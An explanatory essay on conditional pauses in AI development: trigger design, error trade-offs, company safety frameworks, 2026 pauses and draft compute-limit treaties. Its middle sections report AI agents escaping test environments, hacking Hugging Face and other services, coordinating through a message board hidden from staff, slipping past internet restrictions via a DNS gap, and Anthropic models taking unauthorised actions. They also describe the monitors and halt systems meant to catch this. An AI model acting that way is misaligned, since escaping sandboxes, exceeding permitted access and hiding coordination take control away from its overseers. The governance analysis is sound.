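# Conditional triggers for pausing AI development, including unemployment thresholds

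## What a conditional pause is

A conditional pause is a rule, set in advance, that AI development will stop or slow when one condition (the trigger) is met and start again when another is met. Several AI companies have included such rules in their safety policies, researchers have drafted treaties around them, and members of the US Congress have proposed measures that take effect as unemployment rises. Most of the rules apply to frontier models, which are models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far.

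A pause is a stop to a specified activity, such as training models above a certain size, for a set time or until some condition is met. Pacing is a weaker measure that slows the advance of capabilities without stopping it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the leading AI company Anthropic, argues for pacing rather than a pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them behave as intended, and outside evaluators would confirm that the companies had done so.

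The best-known call for a pause had no trigger. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale technological risks, called on every AI laboratory to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. It asked that the pause be public and verifiable, and that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The laboratories had not paused by the time the six months ran out, although more than 30,000 people had signed the letter, according to the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

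The letter used a threshold, "more powerful than GPT-4", to specify which AI training should stop, but not when. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested measuring a system's power by the total computation used in its training run. The FAQs also conceded that the safety work planned for the pause would take longer than six months, so the end date had little to do with when that work would be finished.

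Amodei thinks the 2023 demand made little sense at the time, because nobody could say what to do with the months gained. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, and Amodei says slowing down to study their failures would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Probably the best argument for a conditional pause over an immediate one is that the stop comes later, when researchers have models worth studying and more people can see the danger. It is also easier to sign up to, because nobody has to give up anything today. The opposing worry is that the trigger could fire too late. Testers find only the dangers they thought to look for, and a stop across several companies and countries takes a long time to arrange, perhaps too long if the work begins on the day the test result comes in. The signatories in Le360's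 *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* tried to address that worry without calling for an immediate pause, by asking governments to build the tools for slowing AI before anyone needs them.

### The parts of a trigger

A hypothetical rule might require a developer to stop training larger models if its newest model completes at least 60 of 100 set computer-hacking tasks in two rounds of testing a month apart, and a national testing institute certifies the scores. The pause would last until outside testers had spent thirty days trying to get past the model's safeguards and failed.

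The indicator is the quantity or test result that the trigger depends on, here the number of hacking tasks completed. The threshold is the level at which the action begins, here 60. The indicator must stay at or above the threshold for two rounds, so that a single lucky run does not trigger the action. An economic figure that fluctuates from month to month would need a longer period, or an average.

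The testing institute's job is to declare that the condition holds, because a company that writes the rule, runs the tests and announces the result can leave the question open for as long as it likes. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Several outside safety experts believed the episode may have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's own policy, at which the company had pledged to pause development until it could build better controls. When Fortune (2026) reported this, OpenAI had not confirmed whether the threshold had been met.

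Some commitments lack nearly all of these parts. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds in parentheses that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that building AI safely is possible. This is also a conditional pause, but its indicator is the company's own belief, and outsiders could not tell when that belief had changed.

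In the invented rule the activity that stops is the training of larger models. The existing model stays on sale.

The last part is the release condition, which must hold before the paused work may resume. If the indicator is a capability test, the release condition has to concern the safeguards around the model, because a model that has learned to hack will still score 60 or more after the pause. Unemployment can fall again, so a rule that starts a pause at 10% could end it at, say, 8%. (If both levels were 10%, changes of a tenth of a point could switch the pause on and off every month.) Politicians often leave out the release condition. US senator Bernie Sanders, for example, called for a global pause without specifying its length or the criteria for a restart, according to The Rundown AI's *Sanders takes his global AI pause proposal to Fox News*.

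### What stops

Development means building and training new models, and deployment means putting existing models to use. A rule can stop either without stopping the other. Companies and legislators have proposed stopping each of four activities separately.

A pause can cover all training of new models or only some of it. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller runs and tests continued. Anthropic later delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

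Another is the use of AI to do AI research. A finished model can write code and run experiments for its own successor, and a company can forbid that while continuing to train and sell models. Anthropic has adopted a small version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not apply that model to research aimed at more capable ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer so inadequate as to be nearly beyond words. Part of the trouble lies in what exactly stops. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, point out that research meanwhile carries on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.)

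A pause can also apply to deployment alone, with a company delaying a launch or withdrawing a model from its customers. Rules tend to leave out withdrawal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credits Meta with a detailed four-step process for pausing development, but finds nothing in it about taking a model out of use. A company cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, and the paper suggests that the process omits withdrawal because Meta tends to release its models openly.

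The fourth activity is building data centres, which house the chips used to train and run models. A ban on building them affects both development and deployment, though slowly, because existing data centres keep running.

The choice among the four matters a good deal for economic triggers because employers replace workers with models that are already deployed. Stopping training would prevent the development of the next, more capable model, but employers could keep using every current one.

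### What triggers watch

The invented rule depends on a model's capabilities, as do most company policies. These policies make if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated precaution if a model reaches a stated capability. A capability trigger measures the danger fairly directly, provided that the testers have thought of the right danger.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) favors monitoring computing power. Computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step, and a machine's speed is measured in operations per second (FLOPS). The paper cites 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run and 10²⁰ FLOPS for a cluster of chips as examples of the figures in regulatory proposals. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁵ operations in about 28 hours. A compute threshold is appealing because anyone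 with access to the records can check it, and because it can apply before a dangerous model exists.

A fixed compute limit lets through more dangerous models every year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel regularly revise the limit using capability tests. When a model reaches a given level of performance with less computation than the previous best, the panel would adjust the threshold. This seems a reasonable division of labour, although the panel would then depend on the same imperfect tests that the compute threshold was supposed to avoid. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a substantial safety margin.

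An accident can also serve as the trigger. OpenAI's two-week pause came after its models hacked Hugging Face and four other services (Fortune, 2026). With an accident, there is no dispute about whether the trigger measures something real, but the pause comes after the harm. Waiting for one also relies on the first serious accident being small enough to learn from. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

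Economic triggers depend on a statistic, usually the unemployment rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)* defines the official US rate as the number of unemployed people divided by the labour force (the employed plus the unemployed), times 100. To count as unemployed, a person must have had no job in the survey week, been available for work, and either actively looked for work in the past four weeks or been waiting for recall from a temporary layoff.

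Most actions tied to the unemployment rate so far fall short of a pause. One US bill would tax AI companies more as unemployment rises, according to Allwork.Space's *U.S. Lawmakers Propose An AI Tax That Automatically Rises With Unemployment* (2026). Anthropic has published separate policy proposals for unemployment at 5%, 10% and an "unprecedented" level, which Gizmodo covered when the actual rate was 4.3%. Unlike a test score, which applies to one model from one developer, the unemployment rate covers a whole country and doesn't show how much of a rise AI has caused.

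The remaining kind of trigger depends on how many parties agree to join. In March 2026, a group named Stop the AI Race planned rallies outside three San Francisco companies. Its only demand was that each chief executive publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other laboratory does the same (SFist, 2026). The group claimed that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already said he was open to the idea. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* applies the same kind of condition to employees. Researchers would sign a pledge to stop capability work for K months if at least N people at each frontier laboratory signed too, and a website would keep their names secret until those numbers were reached. The proposal does not specify N or K.

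A trigger that requires every listed laboratory to agree to pause addresses the problem that no company wants to stop alone. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, give this as the reason the industry's own slowdown proposals depend on collaboration. The trigger does not measure danger, and it is fragile, because one refusal among the seven laboratories is enough to keep the other six working.

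### Rules that start a pause and rules that end one

All of these triggers start a pause, but a condition can also end one already in force. The Statement on Superintelligence, a 2025 declaration that the Future of Life Institute lists with more than 134,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would need no trigger to begin, and it would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and strong public support for going ahead.

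The two designs can give opposite results from the same evidence when that evidence is unclear. If experts split evenly on whether a planned model is safe, training continues under a rule that starts a pause on proof of danger, but stays stopped under a prohibition that ends on proof of safety. Much of the disagreement between supporters of conditional and immediate pauses is about who should carry the burden of proof, and rewording the condition will not settle it.

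### False alarms and missed alarms

Any trigger can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a trigger that fires when the harm is absent; a missed alarm is one that stays silent when the harm is present. Suppose the testing institute applies the invented hacking test to 100 models, of which 10 really could carry out a serious attack. Scores are imperfect. One harmless model may have seen the test questions in training, and a dangerous one may do badly because the testers gave it poor instructions. The results might look like this:

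| Threshold (tasks out of 100) | Dangerous models stopped | Missed alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 10 | 0 | 27 |
| 60 | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| 75 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Lowering the threshold from 60 to 45 catches the last two dangerous models but also stops 18 more harmless ones. Raising it to 75 spares most of the harmless models but lets half the dangerous ones through. Even at 60, where the test correctly clears 90% of the harmless models, 9 of the 17 pauses are false alarms because harmless models are much more common.

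The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability, given a model's score, that the danger is real, *M* the harm from a missed alarm, and *F* the harm from a false one. Pausing is the better bet when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the developer should pause once danger is more likely than not. If a missed alarm is nine times as harmful, the threshold falls to 10%. Two people who agree about every score can therefore still want very different thresholds, because one is thinking of human extinction as *M* and the other of years of delayed medicine as *F*. The safety margin that Al Ramiah and colleagues ask for means accepting more false alarms.

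Requiring the score to stay above the threshold for longer has much the same effect as raising the threshold. It reduces false alarms but delays the pause when the danger is real. Only a better indicator reduces both false alarms and delays. Such an indicator is hard to design for unemployment, because an ordinary recession could set off the trigger even if AI didn't cause it, and strong hiring elsewhere could hide jobs lost to AI.

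## Company rules that stop work when a model becomes dangerous

In 2023, AI safety researchers and campaigners debated online whether to demand an immediate pause or a conditional one. Supporters of a conditional pause envisioned testing a model on the tasks it would need to perform to copy itself onto new computers and keep running without human help. Its developer would have to stop once the model managed, say, 80% of these tasks with 80% reliability, and could continue after showing that the model would not cause the feared harm.

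Those figures allow more risk than they appear to. If an escape takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it will complete all ten in about 11% of attempts, assuming that success at one step doesn't affect the next. Over twenty attempts, the chance of at least one escape is about 90%.

Supporters argued that a later pause would give researchers better models to study and would probably last longer. They thought people would tolerate a long pause once they had seen evidence of danger, whereas one that started before there was much evidence might collapse after a few months. Some added that society might get only one chance to pause and should save it for when AI is speeding up its own development. Campaigners for an immediate pause disagreed, arguing that people warm to an idea as they get used to it. OpenAI has since paused twice in three months, which is weak evidence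 against there being only one chance, since a company can repeat a pause far more easily than governments can repeat a treaty.

Critics of the conditional pause objected that models could pass the threshold unnoticed, since capabilities might jump between rounds of testing. They added that once the leading developer had stopped, another laboratory could reach the same capability with a better algorithm, or hobbyists could reach it by modifying a released model. Supporters proposed a safety margin, such as pausing when a model passes only ten of the replication tasks. They also wanted testers to keep examining the strongest models during the pause, and developers to withdraw a released model if outsiders had made it more dangerous.

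Supporters also pointed out that better algorithms undermine an immediate pause in the same way. That's true, but an immediate pause starts with the largest margin, so people who expect sudden jumps in capability will still prefer it. People who expect gradual progress, with some months of warning from the tests, have much less reason to prefer it.

Critics also objected that a stop takes a long time to arrange. Diplomats usually need years to negotiate a treaty, and even a law passed tomorrow could face months of delay and court challenges. Supporters answered that they wanted governments to adopt the rule immediately and postpone only the stop. Their answer seems right, but a conditional demand is harder to explain to the public than "pause AI". Some supporters opposed a public campaign altogether, because they expected public pressure to make companies work on looking safe at the expense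 of actual safety.

### A pause that spreads to rivals

A rule that binds one developer leaves the others free to build the same thing. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, proposed a scheme that would cover all frontier developers. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or designing biological weapons.
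2. When a model fails the tests, its developer pauses.
3. The other developers receive a warning and pause work on similar models.
4. The developer of the failed model isolates it, works out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes when the model reaches a safety threshold.

Alaga and Schuett suggest setting the safety threshold higher than the danger threshold, with harder and more varied tests. Besides pausing training, developers would hold back the launch of the failed model and similar ones, restrict access to similar models already on sale, and stop publishing related research. Alaga and Schuett want the restrictions to slow research as well as launches, because if developers kept improving their algorithms on small models during the pause, capability could jump suddenly when training resumed.

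Alaga and Schuett leave open what score counts as failing and what makes two models similar. A narrow definition of similarity could let a rival carry on with a slightly different design, while a broad one might stop the whole industry because of one company's model. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities, but that is easy to agree on when "sufficiently" has no numerical threshold.

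The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who has the power to enforce the pause and to end it.

| Version | Who checks compliance | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | Each developer for itself |
| Contract between developers | The other developers | The developers together |
| One auditor shared by all developers | The auditor | The auditor |
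| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator |

The scheme depends on rivals cooperating from the third step, when the warning goes out. Until then, a developer only has to restrain itself. After the warning, companies whose own models have passed every test must give up revenue because another company's model failed, and any company that refuses can win customers from those that comply. A contract helps, but a company can break it and pay the penalty, so Alaga and Schuett suggest tying the penalty to revenue. Companies could also abuse the scheme. A leading developer might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back competitors, and one that had fallen behind might want a pause to catch up.

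Competition law is another obstacle, because an agreement between competitors to stop work could break US and EU antitrust law, and US courts may not accept the public benefit as a defence. Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers promise to pause independently of each other and that an auditor pass on the warnings, so that the companies never discuss a pause with each other. They consider a shared auditor the best compromise between what is desirable and what companies might accept, but eventually want a legal requirement. In 2023 they could name only one organisation able to do the auditor's job.

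### What the companies have promised

The companies' policies mostly cover their own models. Their if-then commitments pair a capability with the precaution it requires. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI must have strong safeguards before deploying a model that reaches "High". If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must have them even during development, and it promises to "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

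A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems, using tools but no human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI has two definitions of Critical for self-improvement. Under one, a model is Critical if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and can keep up that pace for several months. If that meant four months, OpenAI would have made twenty months of progress at the 2024 rate before the model counted as Critical. OpenAI acknowledges this delay by calling the definition a lagging indicator. The other definition, an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist, should give earlier warning, but testers would find it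 much harder to measure.

The cybersecurity definition contains no test score, so somebody has to judge whether a model meets it. A group of OpenAI managers called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The condition for ending the halt is also weak. Read literally, it requires only that OpenAI specify adequate safeguards, so the company could end the halt by writing a standard. OpenAI would still have to put the safeguards in place, but it would also decide whether they were good enough.

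OpenAI wrote a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to cover its duties under California and EU law. Its risk procedures apply to models that the company has deployed publicly and, in some cases, internally, so they are of little use for stopping a training run.

In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it "may adjust" its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). The company promised to confirm that the risk had changed before making any adjustment, and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly.

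Anthropic has retreated further. In February 2026, it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and rolled back its promise to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argues in the revised policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe.

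The argument has some force, because if the most careful company drops out, less careful ones will build the most capable models. But every company can use the same argument, however dangerous its model is, and if they all accept it, nobody will stop. Alaga and Schuett started from the same worry and concluded that the rivals should have to stop too. Anthropic could still have promised to pause if its rivals did.

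The companies' policies were weak even before this revision. The December 2025 study that credited Meta with a detailed process for pausing gave low overall scores to all twelve company policies it assessed. The scores cover only what the companies had written, so they don't show whether a company would actually stop work. Anthropic's score is also out of date, because it applies to the company's policy before February 2026.

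### The rules in use in 2026

The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident in July 2026 was the first serious test of these promises. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models that broke out were running with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could see their full capabilities, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

Several outside experts suspected that the models had crossed the Critical threshold. That depends on what counts as a well-protected target and a new kind of attack, which OpenAI's definition does not make clear. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra, which had taken no part in the incident, was the first model it had designated as Critical, so it had evidently not given that designation to the models that did the hacking.

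OpenAI paused some of its work anyway. Immediately after the incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It resumed each type of work once it had checked that doing so was safe. OpenAI announced its two-week pause in reinforcement learning on 18 August, but the pause had begun in late July, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026).

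OpenAI did not conclude until 7 August that Astra might be Critical, so the written trigger had not been met when the pause began, though managers may have seen early signs. Management's judgement therefore set off the pause. OpenAI said it wanted time to bring its monitoring, alignment and security up to the standard that more capable models required. It also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The pause ended after OpenAI had strengthened its research environments, attacked them to look for weaknesses and extended its monitoring. OpenAI named no test result that would have kept the pause going.

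On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra and would slow development until it had the right safeguards. Axios reported that the framework required this. OpenAI acted cautiously by responding before it was sure, which effectively lowered its threshold and raised the chance of a false alarm.

But OpenAI only slowed down, although it had promised a halt in its framework. Some of Astra's training and testing continued in environments that met the stricter security rules, while much of the rest stayed on hold until OpenAI could move it there. When OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical, it was already describing the safeguards for the model's release. OpenAI could reply that it had specified its safeguards by then, and that the framework required a halt only until it did. If so, OpenAI can keep the strongest promise in the framework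 without completely stopping work.

The most exact trigger that OpenAI introduced that summer applies to single training runs and tests. Detectors monitor the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who have 30 minutes to justify continuing by establishing that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, staff are expected to pause the activity. A false alarm here delays one run, whereas a false alarm under the Critical threshold could delay the company's work by months. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

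OpenAI had good reason to want it. In August, its staff explained that agents had been working together for months before the hack, leaving each other notes on a message board that employees did not know about, according to Forlini. This was close to what the critics had worried about in 2023, that a dangerous capability might develop between tests without anyone noticing.

Anthropic also paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after reporting two incidents in late July in which its models had taken unauthorised actions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The pause came about half a year after Anthropic weakened its pledge. The models had internet access by mistake, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and had not broken out of a sandbox, an isolated test environment.

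OpenAI paused before its written trigger was met, and Anthropic paused even though its earlier promise to do so no longer applied. Accidents seem to have influenced both companies more than thresholds did. It is somewhat encouraging that neither company needed a rule to make it stop, but it also means that outsiders could not have predicted either pause or known how long it would last. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed something more predictable than "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

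### The second escape

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around the restrictions on its internet access. The agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use, and sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools.

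In an explanation quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI refers to its safety case, a structured argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. The argument assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI could no longer rely on it once the agent reached the internet.

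A company could turn this into a proper trigger by listing its assumptions in advance and promising to stop whenever one fails. OpenAI seems not to have done so, at least for the wider pause. It wrote that it had "subsequently decided" to extend the stop beyond the affected run, which again suggests that management made the decision.

This time, OpenAI announced a release condition during the pause. It would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The pause ended on 1 October, eleven days after the escape, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The release condition was an improvement on August's, but it still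 let OpenAI decide whether its own repairs had worked. There is some reason to doubt that judgment, because the September escape happened after the company had spent weeks securing its test environments. Kahn takes the escape as a sign that those earlier improvements were insufficient. Outside testers with a month to attack the system might have found the gap first.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, had argued that the Hugging Face incident called for better testing rather than a pause. This is partly right, since the models escaped during a test that OpenAI had not secured well enough, and stopping training for two weeks does not by itself secure anything. But a developer can hardly repair a test environment while thousands of agents are still running in it, and OpenAI made both of its pauses partly to carry out such repairs. Cato's argument is stronger against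 a long industry-wide pause, because many of the companies that had to stop would have no such fault to repair.

OpenAI has begun to move away from triggers. On 28 September, with its second pause still in force, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would put the burden of proof on developers, who could not continue a run without an adequate argument that it was safe. OpenAI describes full safety cases as a goal, and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because AI models behave in new and complex ways at each level of capability.

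## Draft treaties that stop training above a limit

Several groups of researchers have drafted treaties that would cover every developer and no longer leave the decision to pause to the companies. Most of the drafts set a compute threshold. Some call for an inspection above that threshold, which might lead to a pause, and others call for a ban on training above it.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

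*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty under which AI safety institutes would review any model above a compute threshold. These institutes are public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models. They would examine the model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. If they found that it posed an unacceptable risk, through loss of human control, some other malfunction or malicious use, the member states would have to make the developer pause.

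States would also have to arrange audits of each developer's security and risk management, and require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities and report how much computation those customers use. The treaty would ideally cover military and government projects as well as private ones, and it could work only if the United States and China joined.

The proposal gives no figure for the compute threshold, which the institutes would choose and revise. It also does not specify how much risk is unacceptable or what a developer must do before resuming. The burden of proof is also somewhat ambiguous. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but states have to impose a pause only if the institutes determine that it does. If test results were inconclusive, the institutes would not be convinced, but states would not have to impose a pause. Inconclusive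 results are likely, since Britain's institute has acknowledged that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, points out that the tests are also weak evidence of danger. A model that can answer questions about biology may not help an amateur make a weapon. Righetti suggests designing tests that would persuade policymakers to intervene, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with the model's help. A positive result would be a much clearer trigger than "unacceptable risk", but the trial would take time, and the treaty's drafters would have to decide whether development could continue meanwhile.

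The institutes are more independent than a company's own managers, but perhaps not independent enough. Secrecy may prevent each institute from examining in depth any models except those developed in its own country, and the others would have to accept its verdict. An American institute would then decide whether to hold back American companies in a race with China. China had no official national institute when Scholefield and colleagues were writing, although five Chinese bodies together did similar work.

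### Where to set the limit

Earlier proposals did give figures. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, Tolga Bilge, and Robert Trager and colleagues each suggested a training limit for an international agreement, as did the campaign group PauseAI (2024). Some of them added a higher tier, where only a joint international laboratory could train models, and Bilge added a level above which nobody could. The survey by Scholefield and colleagues gives these thresholds, in FLOP:

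| Proposal | Regulation begins | Only a joint laboratory may train | Nobody may train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | 10²⁴ | – |
| Bilge | 10²³ | 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | – | – |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | – | – |

The lowest starting point is ten thousand times smaller than the highest, which suggests that people know little about where the danger begins. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues avoided numbers and defined their tiers as "tolerable" and "unacceptable" risk. Governments have set higher thresholds for milder duties. The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP.

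The computation in a training run is the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the number of seconds. Suppose a developer uses 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 30 days, and each averages 989 trillion operations a second, which is optimistic but achievable:

10,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This run would narrowly exceed Bilge's absolute limit. It would exceed PauseAI's limit after about 12 days and Trager's after 28 hours. Biden's order would not have covered it.

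### Enforcing a limit through chips

Al Ramiah and colleagues call their scheme a Compute Pause Button. It would prevent any training run above the limit, even if no one had found the run dangerous. They rejected capability tests as the trigger because testers fail to foresee some dangers. They also considered how fast chips exchange data with their memory and with each other. Both speeds affect how much work a cluster actually does, but they vary too much between systems to give a clear trigger, so Al Ramiah and colleagues would keep them for follow-up checks.

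The total computation used in training is easier to standardise, and it depends on specialised chips that only a few factories can make. Governments can count those chips, track them and, with some engineering, switch them off.

Offline licensing is the mechanism closest to a pause button. Each chip would run a set number of operations, then stop or slow down until its owner obtained a new licence from a regulator. The regulator could pause training on chips it had approved years earlier by refusing to renew their licences, even if the chips had no internet connection. Manufacturers might be able to add licensing to existing chips through a software update within about a year, but a capable attacker could tamper with the update or forge licences.

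A more secure version, which would take several years of research to develop, would seal each chip in a tamper-proof case with a small supervising processor. The processor would attach a "receipt" to each intermediate result, so that inspectors could add up all the computation behind a finished model. Without these receipts, a developer could get around a limit on each chip by splitting one large run into many small ones.

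Regulators could also restrict the speed of the connections between chips, so that large numbers of them could not easily train one model together. This would probably not work well in the long term. Researchers at Google DeepMind have already trained models across chips with about a hundredth of the connection speed previously needed, with similar results.

An international registry would record each chip's owner and location. Inspectors would compare data centres' logs with the work they had declared, and cloud companies would refuse large amounts of computation to customers they had not verified. Governments could also restrict chip exports and limit chip production. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe these measures as a way to halt training temporarily but give no condition for ending the halt.

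### When the same computation buys more

The main objection to a compute limit is that it becomes less effective as better algorithms reach the same performance with less computation. Estimates of how fast this happens vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which the computation needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of roughly 2 to 6 each year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of 3 to 60. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models trained with similar amounts of computation, and its estimates of their yearly gain in capability differ by a factor of 16.

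The difference matters a lot for a treaty. If the computation needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, a model that now takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train would take 10²³ in a little over four years. At a factor of 60 each year, the same drop would take about 14 months. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

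One response is to keep lowering the limit. Miotti and Wasil want states to review it at least once a year, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest every couple of months. With yearly reviews, the limit would in effect rise to three times its intended level at the slow rate and sixty times at the fast rate. Reviewing it every two months would keep the error to about a factor of two, even at the fast rate. But a lower limit means inspecting smaller clusters of chips, which are harder to find. Barnett expects that governing AI through computation would become infeasible if a dangerous model could eventually be trained on a home computer.

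Another reply is to add capability tests. These can help reset the limit, and they can also be used to determine which models must stop, as in the Conditional Treaty. The second use seems the better way to combine the two indicators, since a test can catch a model that is unusually capable for its size.

The objection may be somewhat overstated. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that much of the measured improvement in algorithms came from training at ever larger scale, and might not have appeared if scale had stayed the same. If so, a treaty that stopped training runs from growing would also slow the algorithmic progress that makes its limit less effective. The limit would then work for longer, though a sudden discovery would still be possible.

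Lowering the limit does little to stop developers from adding capability after the main training run. They can train an existing model further, typically with less than 1% of the original computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). They can also give a finished model more computation for each answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing legal thresholds and finds that none attaches any duty to inference, the running of a finished model. A treaty that copied those thresholds would have the same gap.

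### A halt that starts at once

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2026 conference paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting progress towards superintelligence as soon as the agreement comes into force, without waiting for a dangerous model. Only the restart would be conditional. The team, which includes Barnett, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley.

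The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no approval. The ban is strict even by the standards of 2025, when training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The team's full draft treaty, published under the same title in 2025, also sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of existing models, which closes part of the gap left by such training.

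For runs that need approval, inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and agree in writing. An international technical body could still pause a run if monitoring revealed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". This capability trigger within the halt is about as vague as the Conditional Treaty's, but it matters less because the models would be much smaller.

Within 120 days, states would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities, where inspectors could check its use with cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of the declared work. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, which is probably too long for someone training in secret. But if algorithms improved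 a hundredfold, the same result would take about a week instead of two years. Inspectors may also struggle to find clusters of fewer than 100 chips.

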